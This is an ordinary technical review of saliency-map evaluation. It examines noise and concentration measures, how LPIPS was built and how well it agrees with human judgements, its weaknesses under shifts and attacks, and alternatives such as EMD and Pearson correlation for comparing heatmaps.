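Which method is most concentrated depends on the measure. ERIG has the lowest normalised entropy on all six classifiers, but IDGI has the highest Gini index on five. SmoothGrad has the lowest Gini index on all six, yet its noise scores are better than those of IG, Blur IG and Guided IG on every classifier. This fits the earlier finding that removing speckle doesn't guarantee a good concentration score.

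Myana and colleagues then computed rank correlations over all 36 combinations of method and classifier. They also compared LINV with three measures of stability, which record how much a saliency map changes after a slight change to the image. A positive correlation means that two measures tend to rank the same maps as better.

| Correlation with LINV-C | All 36 combinations | Without ERIG |
|---|---|---|
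| Normalised entropy | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Grey-level entropy | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| JPEG size ratio | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| JPEG error | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Gini index | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Maximum sensitivity (stability) | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Local Lipschitz constant (stability) | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Relative input stability | 0.52 | 0.17 |

The figures for LINV-P are all within 0.06 of these. No correlation between a concentration measure and either noise score exceeds 0.66, or 0.43 without ERIG. Myana and colleagues conclude that removing noise can make a map more concentrated, but that concentration doesn't measure noise. They also make the shuffling argument, which proves this for the Gini index and both entropies without relying on LINV.

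Myana and colleagues' case for LINV as a stand-in for stability is weaker, because LINV depends on the scale of the map. Dividing every value by 1,000 raises LINV by 6 but leaves the picture looking the same. The same division makes maximum sensitivity and the local Lipschitz constant look 1,000 times better. Of the three stability measures, only relative input stability corrects for scale, as they acknowledge, and its correlation with LINV-C is just 0.17 without ERIG. ERIG also tends to produce small values, because its weights add up to 1 over every input in the image, so part of its lead of 6.7 to 10.5 points may come from scale.

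LINV also keeps rising as τ increases, while localisation and faithfulness scores peak at intermediate values. At the extreme, every input gets the same value, so the map is blank and has no noise. Myana and colleagues say that LINV should be used only alongside measures of faithfulness and localisation.

### Two problems with the comparison

Part of the disagreement between entropy and the Gini index comes from preprocessing. Myana and colleagues computed the entropy on an 8-bit greyscale image of each map, but the Gini index on a separate version prepared for display. For IG on ResNet101, the normalised entropy is 0.9976 and the Gini index is 0.70, which cannot both be true of the same array. In a 224 by 224 pixel map, an entropy that high means the pixels have nearly equal shares, so the Gini index can be at most about 0.13. A Gini index of 0.70 would require a normalised entropy of about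 0.92 or less. On ResNet101, only ERIG's two scores could have come from the same array.

The grey pictures probably showed unimportant pixels as mid-grey instead of black, which means the entropy formula scores almost any map as nearly flat. Guided IG's results suggest this. Its grey-level entropy is low, so a few shades must cover most of the picture, but its normalised entropy is close to the maximum, so those shades can't be near black. IG, Blur IG, Guided IG and SmoothGrad all have normalised entropies between 0.9965 and 0.9984 on every classifier, while IDGI and ERIG range from 0.82 to 0.94. IDGI and ERIG never use negative weights, so their maps probably contain few negative values, and zero would then be close to black. If so, the entropy column mostly shows which maps have many negative values. Computing both scores on the same absolute values would show whether this is right.

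The other problem concerns IDGI. Myana and colleagues argue that its maps concentrate on a few noisy spikes instead of the object, and they cite its poor localisation. To measure localisation, they scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, kept the pixels above a threshold, and divided the area shared by those pixels and the outlined object by the area covered by either. They averaged this overlap across 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. On ResNet101, IDGI scored 0.021 and ERIG 0.162.

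Fixed thresholds penalise spiky maps wherever the spikes lie, because a single extreme pixel can push all the others below the threshold. Suppose a map gives 100 to one pixel of the dog, 1 to the rest of the dog and 0 to everything else. All of its value is on the dog, but only one of the dog's 2,000 pixels passes the threshold, so the map's overlap with the outline is only 0.0005.

The score also favours large masks. IDGI's nearly empty masks agreed with the outlines on 63% of pixels, so background must make up roughly 63% of the average image. A mask covering the whole image would then have an overlap of about 0.37, more than twice ERIG's score.

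A fairer test is the share of the map's total value inside the outline, which Karagoz and colleagues list among the scores that need no threshold. Myana and colleagues didn't report it for these images, but they ran a related test on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds built from known parts. The test adds up the attribution within each part and checks whether the highlighted parts include enough to identify the species. With a ResNet-50, ERIG scored 0.968, IDGI 0.934 and IG 0.920. On a second check, which penalises highlighting parts that the model ignores, ERIG scored 0.872, IG 0.810 and IDGI 0.788. ERIG beat IDGI on both checks, but by far less than the nearly eightfold difference in overlap. The low overlap is therefore poor evidence that IDGI's spikes miss the object.

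## How does LPIPS work, and what was it fitted to?

LPIPS compares two images, unlike the scores covered so far, which each take a single saliency map. It returns a distance that is zero for identical images and should be larger the more different they look to a person. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) proposed it because pixel-by-pixel measures often disagree with human judgments of similarity. For example, blurring a photograph changes most pixels only slightly, but people notice it at once.

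### From two images to one distance

LPIPS relies on a neural network that has already learned some other task, usually classifying photographs. The calculation has five steps:

1. Run both images through the network and save the output of several layers. Each layer's output is a grid, and each position in the grid holds a list of features, one per channel. A channel responds to one kind of pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle.
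2. Scale the list at each position to unit length, so that its squares add up to 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's at the same position, and multiply each channel's difference by that channel's weight.
4. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
5. Average over all positions in the grid, then add up the layers.

As a formula, the distance between images x and y is

d(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / Nₗ) × Σᵢ Σₖ [wₗₖ × (x̂ₗᵢₖ − ŷₗᵢₖ)]²

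where x̂ₗᵢₖ and ŷₗᵢₖ are the scaled features in layer l, position i and channel k, wₗₖ is the channel's weight, and Nₗ is the number of positions in the layer.

For example, a layer might have two positions and two channels, with channel weights of 1 and 0.5. At the first position, the features are 3 and 4 in one image and 4 and 3 in the other. Both vectors have length 5, and dividing by that length gives 0.6 and 0.8 for the first image and 0.8 and 0.6 for the second. The differences are −0.2 and 0.2, which become −0.2 and 0.1 after weighting, and their squares add up to 0.05. At the second position, the features are 6 and 8 in one image and 3 and 4 in the other. Dividing each vector by its length gives 0.6 and 0.8 for both images, so the difference is zero. The layer contributes the average over the two positions, 0.025.

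The second position shows that LPIPS compares the mix of features at each position and ignores their overall strength.

### The human judgements

Zhang and colleagues fitted the LPIPS weights to human judgments of image similarity. There are 1,152 of these weights with AlexNet, an early image classifier, and 1,472 with VGG. The standard version leaves the network itself unchanged.

To fit and test LPIPS, Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 judgements in a dataset called BAPPS. They cut 64-by-64-pixel patches from photographs and made two distorted versions of each. Some distortions were ordinary, such as blur, noise, colour changes, warping and JPEG compression. Others came from 96 small neural networks that reproduced images imperfectly. A separate test set used the output of real programs that enlarge photographs, remove blur from video, colour black-and-white pictures or create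 in-between video frames.

In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test, online workers saw the original patch and both versions, and chose the version closer to the original. Each choice took about three seconds. Zhang and colleagues kept the patches small so that people would judge low-level appearance and not the meaning of the scene.

To fit the weights, the software computes the LPIPS distance from the original to each version. A small extra network turns the two distances into a predicted vote, and training adjusts this network and the channel weights to match the real votes as closely as possible. Training also resets any negative weight to zero, because a bigger difference in some feature shouldn't reduce the distance between two images. With AlexNet, about half of the weights ended at zero, including 80% of those in the first layer, which detects the simplest patterns.

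People can choose what "closer" means in such a test. As a check, Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment in which people saw two patches for one second each and decided whether they were the same. Metrics that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.93.

In both experiments, the workers only compared patches with each other and never rated how sharp, noisy or focused a single patch was.

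### How often LPIPS agrees with people

Five people judged each test patch, and a metric's score is the share of them who made the same choice as the metric. If four people chose the first version and one chose the second, a metric that picks the first scores 80%. Guessing scores 50% on average. These are the 2018 results:

| Measure | Ordinary distortions | Distortions by neural networks | Real programs | Average of all six test sets |
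|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-by-pixel difference | 59.9% | 77.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 60.3% | 79.1% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| Untrained network, equal weights | 60.5% | 80.7% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| AlexNet, equal weights | 70.6% | 83.1% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 73.9% | 83.4% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 76.0% | 82.8% | 64.1% | 69.2% |
| AlexNet, all layers retrained on the judgements | 77.7% | 83.5% | 64.3% | 69.7% |
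| People, as published | 80.8% | 84.4% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

LPIPS clearly beat SSIM, but little of its lead came from the human judgements. AlexNet with equal weights already scored 68.9%, and fitting the weights to the judgements added 0.9 points. On the real programs, which weren't used in the fitting, the gain was only 0.3 points. Retraining the whole network on the judgements raised its score on the kinds of distortion it had trained on but lowered it on the real programs. LPIPS therefore resembles human judgement mostly because of what AlexNet learned by classifying photographs.

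The published figure for agreement between people, 73.9%, seems too high. For a 4–1 vote, Zhang and colleagues calculate agreement as 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, which counts each vote as agreeing with itself. Five voters form ten pairs, and after a 4–1 vote only six of those pairs agree, or 60%. The same correction lowers the average to (5 × 0.739 − 1) / 4 = 67.4%. If that is right, LPIPS matched a typical person's choice slightly more often than another person did. This is possible because a metric that consistently matches the majority will agree with more votes than people who sometimes choose differently.

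### Using it on other pictures

LPIPS compares a picture with a reference image, so it can't score a picture on its own. Both pictures need three colour channels, so a greyscale picture has to be converted first. PyPI's *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, the page for the official software, specifies pixel values between −1 and 1. Lightning AI's *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)*, which documents another common version, has the same default but also offers a setting for values between 0 and 1. If a user forgets that setting, the software gives no warning, because values between 0 and 1 also fall within the default range. It then treats black as mid-grey and halves the contrast.

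A raw LPIPS distance is hard to interpret without a reference value. In Lightning AI's example, pairs of unrelated random-noise images have an average distance of only about 0.10, although they differ at nearly every pixel. That example uses SqueezeNet, a very small classifier, and other networks give distances on different scales. The PyPI page includes a request for researchers to report which version they used.

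Averaging over positions also discards the location of a difference. If one position in a hundred contributes 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, the layer's average is 0.005, the same as if every position contributed 0.005. *Beyond Spatio-Temporal Priors* (2026), which matches points between images, keeps the grid of distances instead, so it can restrict the score to the region visible in both images.

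The weights and the test results all come from photographs. LPIPS matches people's judgements of blurred or badly coloured photographs well, but this doesn't show that it would match their judgements of diagrams, line drawings or heatmaps.

### Small shifts

LPIPS compares features at matching positions, so moving one image slightly can change the distance. Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, first tested whether people notice such shifts. Thirty participants viewed pairs of photographs side by side and called them the same in 80.7% of trials with a one-pixel shift and 93.3% of trials with no shift.

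Ghildyal and Liu then shifted both distorted versions of each BAPPS patch, but not the original, and counted how often a metric changed its choice:

| Metric | 64-pixel patches, shift of 1 | 64-pixel patches, shift of 3 | 256-pixel patches, shift of 1 | 256-pixel patches, shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 13.1% | 32.7% | 3.2% | 13.7% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 6.8% | 9.7% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Ghildyal and Liu's modified LPIPS | 3.5% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
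| PIM-1 | 1.6% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

*An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) introduced PIM, which learns from neighbouring video frames instead of human votes. These frames often differ by a small movement, which may be why PIM tolerates shifts so well.

These changes reduce the accuracy of LPIPS very little, and small shifts affect SSIM more. When the PIM paper shifted the original patches by three pixels, the 2AFC score fell by 0.27 points for LPIPS and by 11.1 for MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that works at several scales. The choice LPIPS made presumably changed mostly where the two versions were about equally close to the original. *Real-Time Radiance Fields for Single-Image Portrait View Synthesis* (2023) also found that a small misalignment barely changes LPIPS but changes SSIM a lot.

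### The choice of network

Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, found that better classifiers make a better LPIPS only up to a fairly low accuracy. They tested hundreds of networks on BAPPS with equal channel weights. EfficientNet-B5 classified 66.3% of small ImageNet pictures correctly and scored 67.2% on BAPPS. ResNet-18 classified only 52.0% correctly but scored 68.5%, and AlexNet, older and weaker than both, scored 68.9%. Some shallow networks that they stopped training early reached 70.2%, as good as any of the 2018 versions fitted to human votes. They tested several explanations but couldn't confirm any.

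These differences can be much larger on unusual images. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) started from random noise and altered it until a classifier represented it almost exactly like a chosen photograph. They then tested whether the result looked more like the photograph or the original noise. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, people chose the photograph 99.5% of the time. LPIPS rated the photograph as closer 53.6% of the time on average, with a spread of about 21 points across four versions that used different networks or weights.

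Nanda and colleagues still considered LPIPS a reliable substitute for human judges because it ranked the classifiers similarly. LPIPS did separate the adversarially trained classifiers from the ordinary ones, for which both people and LPIPS almost always chose the noise. But among the three adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, people ranked ResNet-50 first, while LPIPS ranked VGG-16 first.

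### Deliberate attacks

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) showed in *E-LPIPS* that LPIPS can fail badly in both directions. They altered images until they looked completely different from the original, while keeping the LPIPS distance as small as that of a slightly noisy copy. They also made changes that people could hardly see but that produced large distances, which with VGG averaged 3.1 times the typical distance between two unrelated images in their dataset.

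Their remedy, E-LPIPS, applies the same random shift, flip, colour change and shrinking to both images, computes the distance, and averages over many repetitions. It also uses more of the network's layers. Against E-LPIPS, the second attack reached only 0.63 times the typical distance between unrelated images. Agreement with people was 69.2%, between the figures for ordinary LPIPS with VGG and with SqueezeNet.

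E-LPIPS did worse than LPIPS in Ghildyal and Liu's shift test, changing its choice on about 5.8% of the 256-pixel patches. But the rate was almost the same for shifts of one, two and three pixels, so the changes probably came from the randomness of E-LPIPS, not the shift. Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 repetitions when precision matters.

Other metrics have the same problem. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) reversed the rankings of every metric they tested with changes too faint to see. *R-LPIPS* (2023) proposes an adversarially robust version of LPIPS. Such attacks need software that searches for a metric's weak spots, so they matter most when a program is trained to produce images with a low LPIPS distance, and less when someone measures the distance between two existing images.

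### Perceptual metrics in 2026

Researchers still use BAPPS as a test of low-level similarity, as *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) does, but LPIPS is no longer the most accurate metric on it. Zhao, Lin and Zhu (2026), in *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment*, compared a wide range of metrics on three sets of human choices:

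| Metric | BAPPS | PieAPP | NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 64.1% | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| LPIPS | 66.2% | 64.0% | 74.5% |
| DISTS | 67.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| DreamSim | 68.3% | 71.9% | 95.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues' model | 68.8% | 71.0% | 85.9% |
| Highest possible score | 79.7% | 76.6% | 100% |

PieAPP and BAPPS contain distorted pictures, while NIGHTS contains variations made by image generators. DISTS compares summaries of the features over the whole image instead of matching them position by position. DreamSim was trained on about 20,000 human-judged sets of three synthetic images and, according to *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024), is meant to capture layout, pose and content. It scores 95.7% on NIGHTS partly because both come from the same project.

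LPIPS scores 3.6 points lower in Zhao and colleagues' evaluation than in Zhang and colleagues' 2018 evaluation. Zhao and colleagues weighted every set of patches equally, while Zhang and colleagues weighted the six test sets equally. This difference explains only about 0.4 points of the drop. The rest probably comes from settings such as the network or the image size.

The gap between the best metric and the highest possible score on BAPPS is also smaller than it looks, because reaching that score requires always siding with the majority of five voters. If all five tossed coins, the majority would still hold 69% of the votes on average, but no metric could predict which side that was.

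Results depend heavily on the choice of test. *JLD* (2026) introduces a new metric and tests it on KADID-10k, a set of distorted photographs with human quality ratings. The new metric identified the better-rated of two pictures in 93.3% of cases, DISTS in 93.0%, LPIPS with VGG in 82.9%, a simple pixel-by-pixel measure in 81.2% and SSIM in 78.4%. These figures are much higher than those for BAPPS because the test left out pairs with similar ratings. But LPIPS was only 1.7 points ahead of the pixel-by-pixel measure.

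Some recent metrics don't use deep networks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether deep features are necessary and builds a distance from linear prediction. *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) reports that its hand-designed measure matches people's choices on BAPPS better than other low-level measures do, and nearly as well as the deep ones. Both results come from the people who designed the metrics.

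LPIPS puts every pair of images on a single scale, although one person may judge similarity mainly by colour and another by composition. Even a more accurate metric would need a definition of "similar". *CLPIPS* (2026) cites evidence that existing metrics agree only moderately with people's rankings of AI-generated images, and proposes a version of LPIPS personalised to the user.

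## Can LPIPS measure how focused a saliency map is?

LPIPS can't score how focused a single saliency map is, because it measures the distance between two images. Comparing two maps with each other shows that they differ, but not which one is more focused. The formula squares the differences between their features, so the distance between a tight blob and a blurred one is the same in either order.

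A researcher could still give each map its own score by comparing it with a reference image chosen by a fixed rule, such as a blank map or a blurred copy of the same map, but what the score measured would depend on the rule.

### What different reference images would measure

Comparing the map with a blurred copy of itself comes closest to testing sharpness. Blurring removes fine detail, so a detailed map ends up far from its copy, while a smooth map barely changes. But speckle is also fine detail, so a speckled map ends up far from its copy too.

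Squared pixel differences, summed over the whole map, give a rough idea of the effect. LPIPS should also respond to lost detail, although these sums aren't LPIPS distances. The table uses the 100-by-100 maps of the dog photograph and copies of them blurred by averaging over 5-by-5 squares.

| Map | Difference from its own blurred copy | Difference from a blank map |
|---|---|---|
| Tight blob | 16 | 100 |
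| Scattered pixels | about 95 | 100 |
| Blurred blob | 1.4 | 71 |
| Blob with speckle | about 24 | about 143 |
| Blob on the ball | 16 | 100 |

The distance between a map and its blurred copy is six times as large for the scattered pixels as for the tight blob, so the scattered pixels would score as the sharpest of the five. Adding speckle to the tight blob also raises its score.

A blank map works quite well as a reference for pixel differences. If we first divide each saliency map by its total, its squared difference from a blank map is the sum of its squared pixel values. This sum is 1 when one pixel has all the saliency, 0.01 for the tight blob and 0.0001 for a flat map, so it measures concentration.

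LPIPS would probably rank the maps the other way round, putting the compact blob closer to the blank map than the speckled one. It averages over all positions, and a compact blob mainly changes the features near it, while speckle changes them everywhere. We could treat a low distance as a sign of focus, but a blank map would then get a perfect score.

Using the input photograph as the reference would favour maps that trace its edges. Adebayo and colleagues showed why this is a problem by comparing saliency maps with the output of an edge detector. For some methods, the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar by SSIM, and they also failed the randomisation test.

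Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Integrated Gradients maps for these networks still showed the structure of the input, especially for handwritten digits. A map could therefore score well for resembling the photograph even if the network had learned nothing useful about the classes.

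Such edges can arise in a very small network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over a grey image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine nearby responses were positive. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there. Both change at an edge, even when the filter weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they don't prove it.

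The photograph would also favour some classifiers over others. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured the correlation between the logarithms of saliency and edge strength. It was about +0.56 for two robust networks, which resist small changes to the input, and −0.45 for an ordinary network, although the maps from all three highlighted the same object.

Another method's map could also serve as the reference, but the score would then measure agreement between methods. If the reference came from Grad-CAM, a detailed map would score worse for its detail, even if the detail was correct. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) found substantial differences between methods' maps for the same ResNet-50, and nobody knows the true map.

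Comparing two maps from the same method makes more sense when the question is whether something changed. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compares a model's heatmaps before and after quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) looks at how mammogram heatmaps change with radiation dose and image rotation. Both describe measuring the change with SSIM and the overlap of highlighted regions. These comparisons test stability, and a map can be stable without being focused.

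Using a map made by people as the reference would test whether the model's map resembles human attention. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) compares saliency maps with masks that participants made for the correct label and for a wrong one. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) uses records of where people looked, and keeps only the evidence for the class because gaze has no equivalent of evidence against it. Neither reference would suit the wolf classifier that relied on snow, because a faithful map of that classifier would probably look very different from one made by people.

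The last option is to hide the less salient parts of the photograph and measure the LPIPS distance from the original. This at least compares photographs, which is what LPIPS was made for. But a map that keeps the whole photograph would get a perfect distance of zero, much as Fake-CAM got an excellent Average Drop. Even if every map hid the same number of pixels, hiding detailed grass would probably increase the distance more than hiding plain sky, whether or not the classifier used either.

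Perceptual distances between photographs do have a place in explanation methods. LIME, for example, gives more weight to altered images that are close to the original, and its standard measure of closeness is

cosine similarity = √(patches kept / all patches)

The similarity is 0.71 whichever 25 of the 50 patches remain, so hiding sky counts as much as hiding the dog's face. *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (2022) argues for a perceptual measure such as MS-SSIM instead. *LeapFactual* (2025) uses LPIPS, SSIM and a pixel-based measure to compare a photograph with its counterfactual, a version altered to change the classifier's answer. In both cases the aim is to measure how different two photographs look.

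### LPIPS as a test of gradient maps

Srinivas and colleagues made the clearest use of LPIPS on saliency maps. They wanted to explain why the gradients of robust classifiers look like recognisable objects instead of speckle.

Natural photographs make up a tiny part of all possible arrays of pixels. Some small changes turn one plausible photograph into another, while others add something closer to static. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small random changes, a classifier is insensitive to the static-like ones to exactly the extent that its gradient points along the plausible ones. They argued that robust training makes classifiers insensitive to static-like changes, and that this is why their gradients look meaningful.

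To test this, they needed a reference for what a good gradient looks like. Ideally they would have used the gradient of a perfect classifier, but nobody has one. They used the "score" of a diffusion model instead. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its score gives the direction in which each pixel should change to make the image more probable:

score = (denoised image − original image) / σ²

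Here σ is the assumed noise level. If the denoised pixel is 0.6, the original is 0.5, and σ is 0.5, the score at that pixel is (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5² = 0.4.

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, using three kinds of robust training at many strengths. They computed each classifier's gradients and used the AlexNet version of LPIPS to measure their distance from the score. They plotted one minus this distance, so higher values meant greater similarity. They repeated this with ten random seeds.

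For all three kinds of training, similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. The classifiers near the peak were still accurate. Stronger training made classifiers insensitive even to changes that turned one plausible image into another, and their accuracy dropped. The same rise and fall appeared on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Srinivas and colleagues found only the rise on full-sized ImageNet pictures, but there they used existing robust classifiers and didn't train any excessively robust ones.

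This is good evidence that moderate robustness makes gradients look more like the score. The pattern held with a different type of diffusion model on CIFAR-10, and the example images matched the LPIPS results. Before running the LPIPS comparisons, Srinivas and colleagues chose the noise levels that made the score look best. Choosing them beforehand reduces the risk that they picked a setting that favoured their theory, but they still selected the reference partly for its appearance.

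The experiment doesn't measure focus, and their own theory shows why the score would be a poor reference for it. Suppose a perfect classifier gives a photograph an 80% chance of being a dog and a 20% chance of being a cat. Its gradient for "dog" is

dog score − (0.8 × dog score + 0.2 × cat score) = 0.2 × (dog score − cat score)

If the background is equally likely with either animal, it contributes the same amount to both scores and cancels out. The perfect gradient is therefore zero there, but the diffusion model's score isn't. A classifier whose gradient covered the background could be closer to the reference than one whose gradient ignored it.

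Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a stand-in. They also note that in a dataset with many varied classes, the background may carry information about the class and so wouldn't cancel out. The objection is therefore strongest for datasets where the background is irrelevant.

### The missing test with people

A literature search found no study that compares LPIPS distances between heatmaps with people's judgements of the same heatmaps. Quantus is a toolkit for evaluating explanations, and its *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* lists three measures under "complexity": Sparseness, Complexity and Effective Complexity. Unlike LPIPS, none of them compares a map with a second image.

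The nearest human test is the experiment in which Nanda and colleagues altered random noise until a classifier represented it like a photograph. The table shows how often people and LPIPS chose the photograph over the original noise as the closer match, for adversarially trained classifiers:

| Dataset and classifier | People | LPIPS, average of four versions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: DenseNet-121 | 98.7% | 91.8% |
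| CIFAR-10: ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10: Inception-v3 | 82.0% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10: VGG-16 | 38.8% | 4.0% |
| ImageNet: ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet: VGG-16 | 95.5% | 59.4% |
| ImageNet: ResNet-18 | 93.2% | 53.4% |

On CIFAR-10, LPIPS ranked the four classifiers in the same order as people did, although it chose the photograph less often. On ImageNet, it disagreed with people on many individual images. When the task was to match each altered ImageNet image to one of three photographs, people were correct 92% to 99% of the time and LPIPS 65% to 71%, compared with 33% for guessing.

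Nanda and colleagues also repeated the two-image choice test with pictures of noise instead of photographs. This is the part of the study closest to a speckled saliency map. For the robust ImageNet ResNet-50, the share of people who chose the intended picture fell from 99.5% to 71% with one type of noise and to 94% with another. Only people took this test, so it gives no information about LPIPS.

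The ImageNet results are a reason to be cautious about using LPIPS on individual pictures that don't look like ordinary photographs, which include most saliency maps.

### What the formula predicts

The LPIPS formula suggests what would happen if we changed the tight blob's map and compared the result with the original. The right-hand column lists these predictions, which have not been tested directly.

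| Change to the tight blob's map | Gini index | Predicted LPIPS distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the pixels | unchanged | large |
| Shift the blob by one pixel | unchanged | small |
| Move the blob to the ball | unchanged | moderate |
| Blur the map | almost unchanged | moderate |
| Redraw the map in colour | unchanged | possibly large |
| Keep only the top 1% of pixels | unchanged | zero |

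LPIPS should detect shuffling, which the Gini index can't do. But it would also give a distance above zero for two shuffled versions of the same random noise, even though they look alike and are equally unfocused.

Moving the blob changes localisation but not focus, yet the LPIPS distance between the original and moved maps would be above zero. Suppose one layer has 100 positions, the blob affects four of them, and each position contributes 0.5 when the blob is present in one map and absent from the other. After the move, four positions have lost the blob and four have gained it, so the layer contributes 8 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.04. Moving the blob 20 pixels or 40 pixels gives the same figure. The two moves might give different figures in deeper layers, because each position there covers a larger part of the picture.

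The choice of colour scale could affect LPIPS even more. Software often draws heatmaps with a rainbow scale that runs from blue through green and yellow to red, which turns a smooth blob into a set of coloured rings. LPIPS could treat the rings as edges, although the saliency values change gradually. Two papers that used different colour scales could therefore report different distances for the same pair of maps.

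Converting the map to three identical grey channels would avoid this problem, but other display problems would remain. According to Lightning AI, the smallest image LPIPS accepts depends on the network. A 7-by-7 Grad-CAM grid would need to be enlarged first, and enlarging it by copying cells would create hard edges that smooth interpolation would not.

The effect of top-k masking would depend on the map. The brightest 1% of the tight blob's map is the whole blob, so masking changes nothing. In the speckled version, the same mask removes all the speckle outside the blob. The LPIPS distance might be large even though the speckle was faint, because LPIPS scales the features at each position to unit length, which can amplify weak texture. In a smooth map, masking would also add a hard border where the values fall below the cutoff.

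The share of a saliency map's total value in its top 10% of pixels measures concentration directly. The LPIPS distance between the map and a copy with all other pixels masked could also reflect concentration, since a concentrated map loses little when masked, but texture and borders would affect that distance too.

Masking could also lower the LPIPS distance between two different maps. If each map keeps only its top 10% of pixels, at least 80% of the picture is black in both. Most positions in that shared black area would add little to the LPIPS average, even if the maps highlighted different objects.

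### Comparing two maps

LPIPS makes more sense for measuring how different two heatmaps look. It might help show whether compression has visibly damaged a heatmap, or whether two programs draw the same map in much the same way. Unlike the Gini index, it takes position into account, and it is less sensitive than SSIM to small misalignments.

*ChatVis* (2025), which uses a language model to create scientific visualisations, points out that pixel-by-pixel measures penalise slight shifts and small colour differences that people would hardly mind. It describes LPIPS as one alternative. Its pictures are closer to heatmaps than the photographs in BAPPS, but that doesn't show that LPIPS matches human judgements of heatmaps.

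If the question is how far the underlying values have changed, it is better to compare the arrays. SSIM can do this, as can the earth mover's distance (EMD). To calculate EMD, we scale both maps so that their values add up to 1, then find the cheapest way to turn one map into the other by moving value between pixels:

EMD = smallest possible Σ (amount moved × distance moved)

The next table compares both measures with the Pearson correlation, which *Bridging Human and Model Attention* uses alongside two other measures. Each row shows the effect of a different change to the tight blob's map, assuming the blob starts in the middle of the photograph. SSIM uses 7-by-7-pixel patches and its usual constants.

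| Change | SSIM (1 = identical) | EMD in pixels (0 = identical) | Pearson correlation (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 1 pixel | about 0.99 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Move by 20 pixels | about 0.94 | 20 | −0.01 |
| Move by 40 pixels | about 0.94 | 40 | −0.01 |
| Add the faint speckle | about 0.04 | about 29 | about 0.96 |
| Shuffle all the pixels | about 0.6 | about 34 | about 0 |

SSIM gives poor results here. When the blob moves to a different part of the photograph, about 94% of the patches are black in both maps and count as identical, so SSIM stays high. A high SSIM may therefore mean only that both maps are mostly black. When faint speckle covers the black area, SSIM falls almost to zero, although the blob is still in place and easy to see.

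EMD is the only one of the three that distinguishes a move of 20 pixels from a move of 40. But it also scores the faint speckle as a bigger change than moving the blob 20 pixels, because the speckle holds five sixths of the map's total value and EMD has to move nearly all of it back to the blob. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) describes the same tendency in predictions of where people look, with maps that spread their value over a larger area generally getting worse EMD scores.

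The Pearson correlation handles the speckle much better, but once the salient regions no longer overlap, it gives almost the same value however far apart they are. Reporting it with EMD would show whether the maps have the same pattern and roughly how far the saliency has moved.

A higher EMD score is better in some papers and worse in others. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) divides the distance by the longest distance between any two pixels and subtracts the result from 1, so higher is better. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) does the same division but doesn't subtract, so lower is better. A blob 20 pixels from its target in a 100-by-100 map scores 0.86 by the first formula and 0.14 by the second.

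EMD can also measure the compactness of a single map if the reference has all its value at the map's centre of mass. EMD is then the average distance from that centre, which is about 4 pixels for the tight blob and 38 for the scattered pixels. Like the measure of spread described earlier, EMD would give a poor score to a map that correctly highlights two dogs far apart.

EMD does not necessarily match what people see when they compare maps. Xia, Li and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments*, using maps that predict where people look in a photograph. Sixteen people answered 8,400 questions each, choosing which of two predicted maps was closer to a map of real eye movements. On 50 test photographs, EMD agreed with their choices 47.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The Pearson correlation agreed 55.9% of the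 time. The best of the established measures, which uses the order of the values and corrects for people's tendency to look at the centre, agreed 71.6% of the time.

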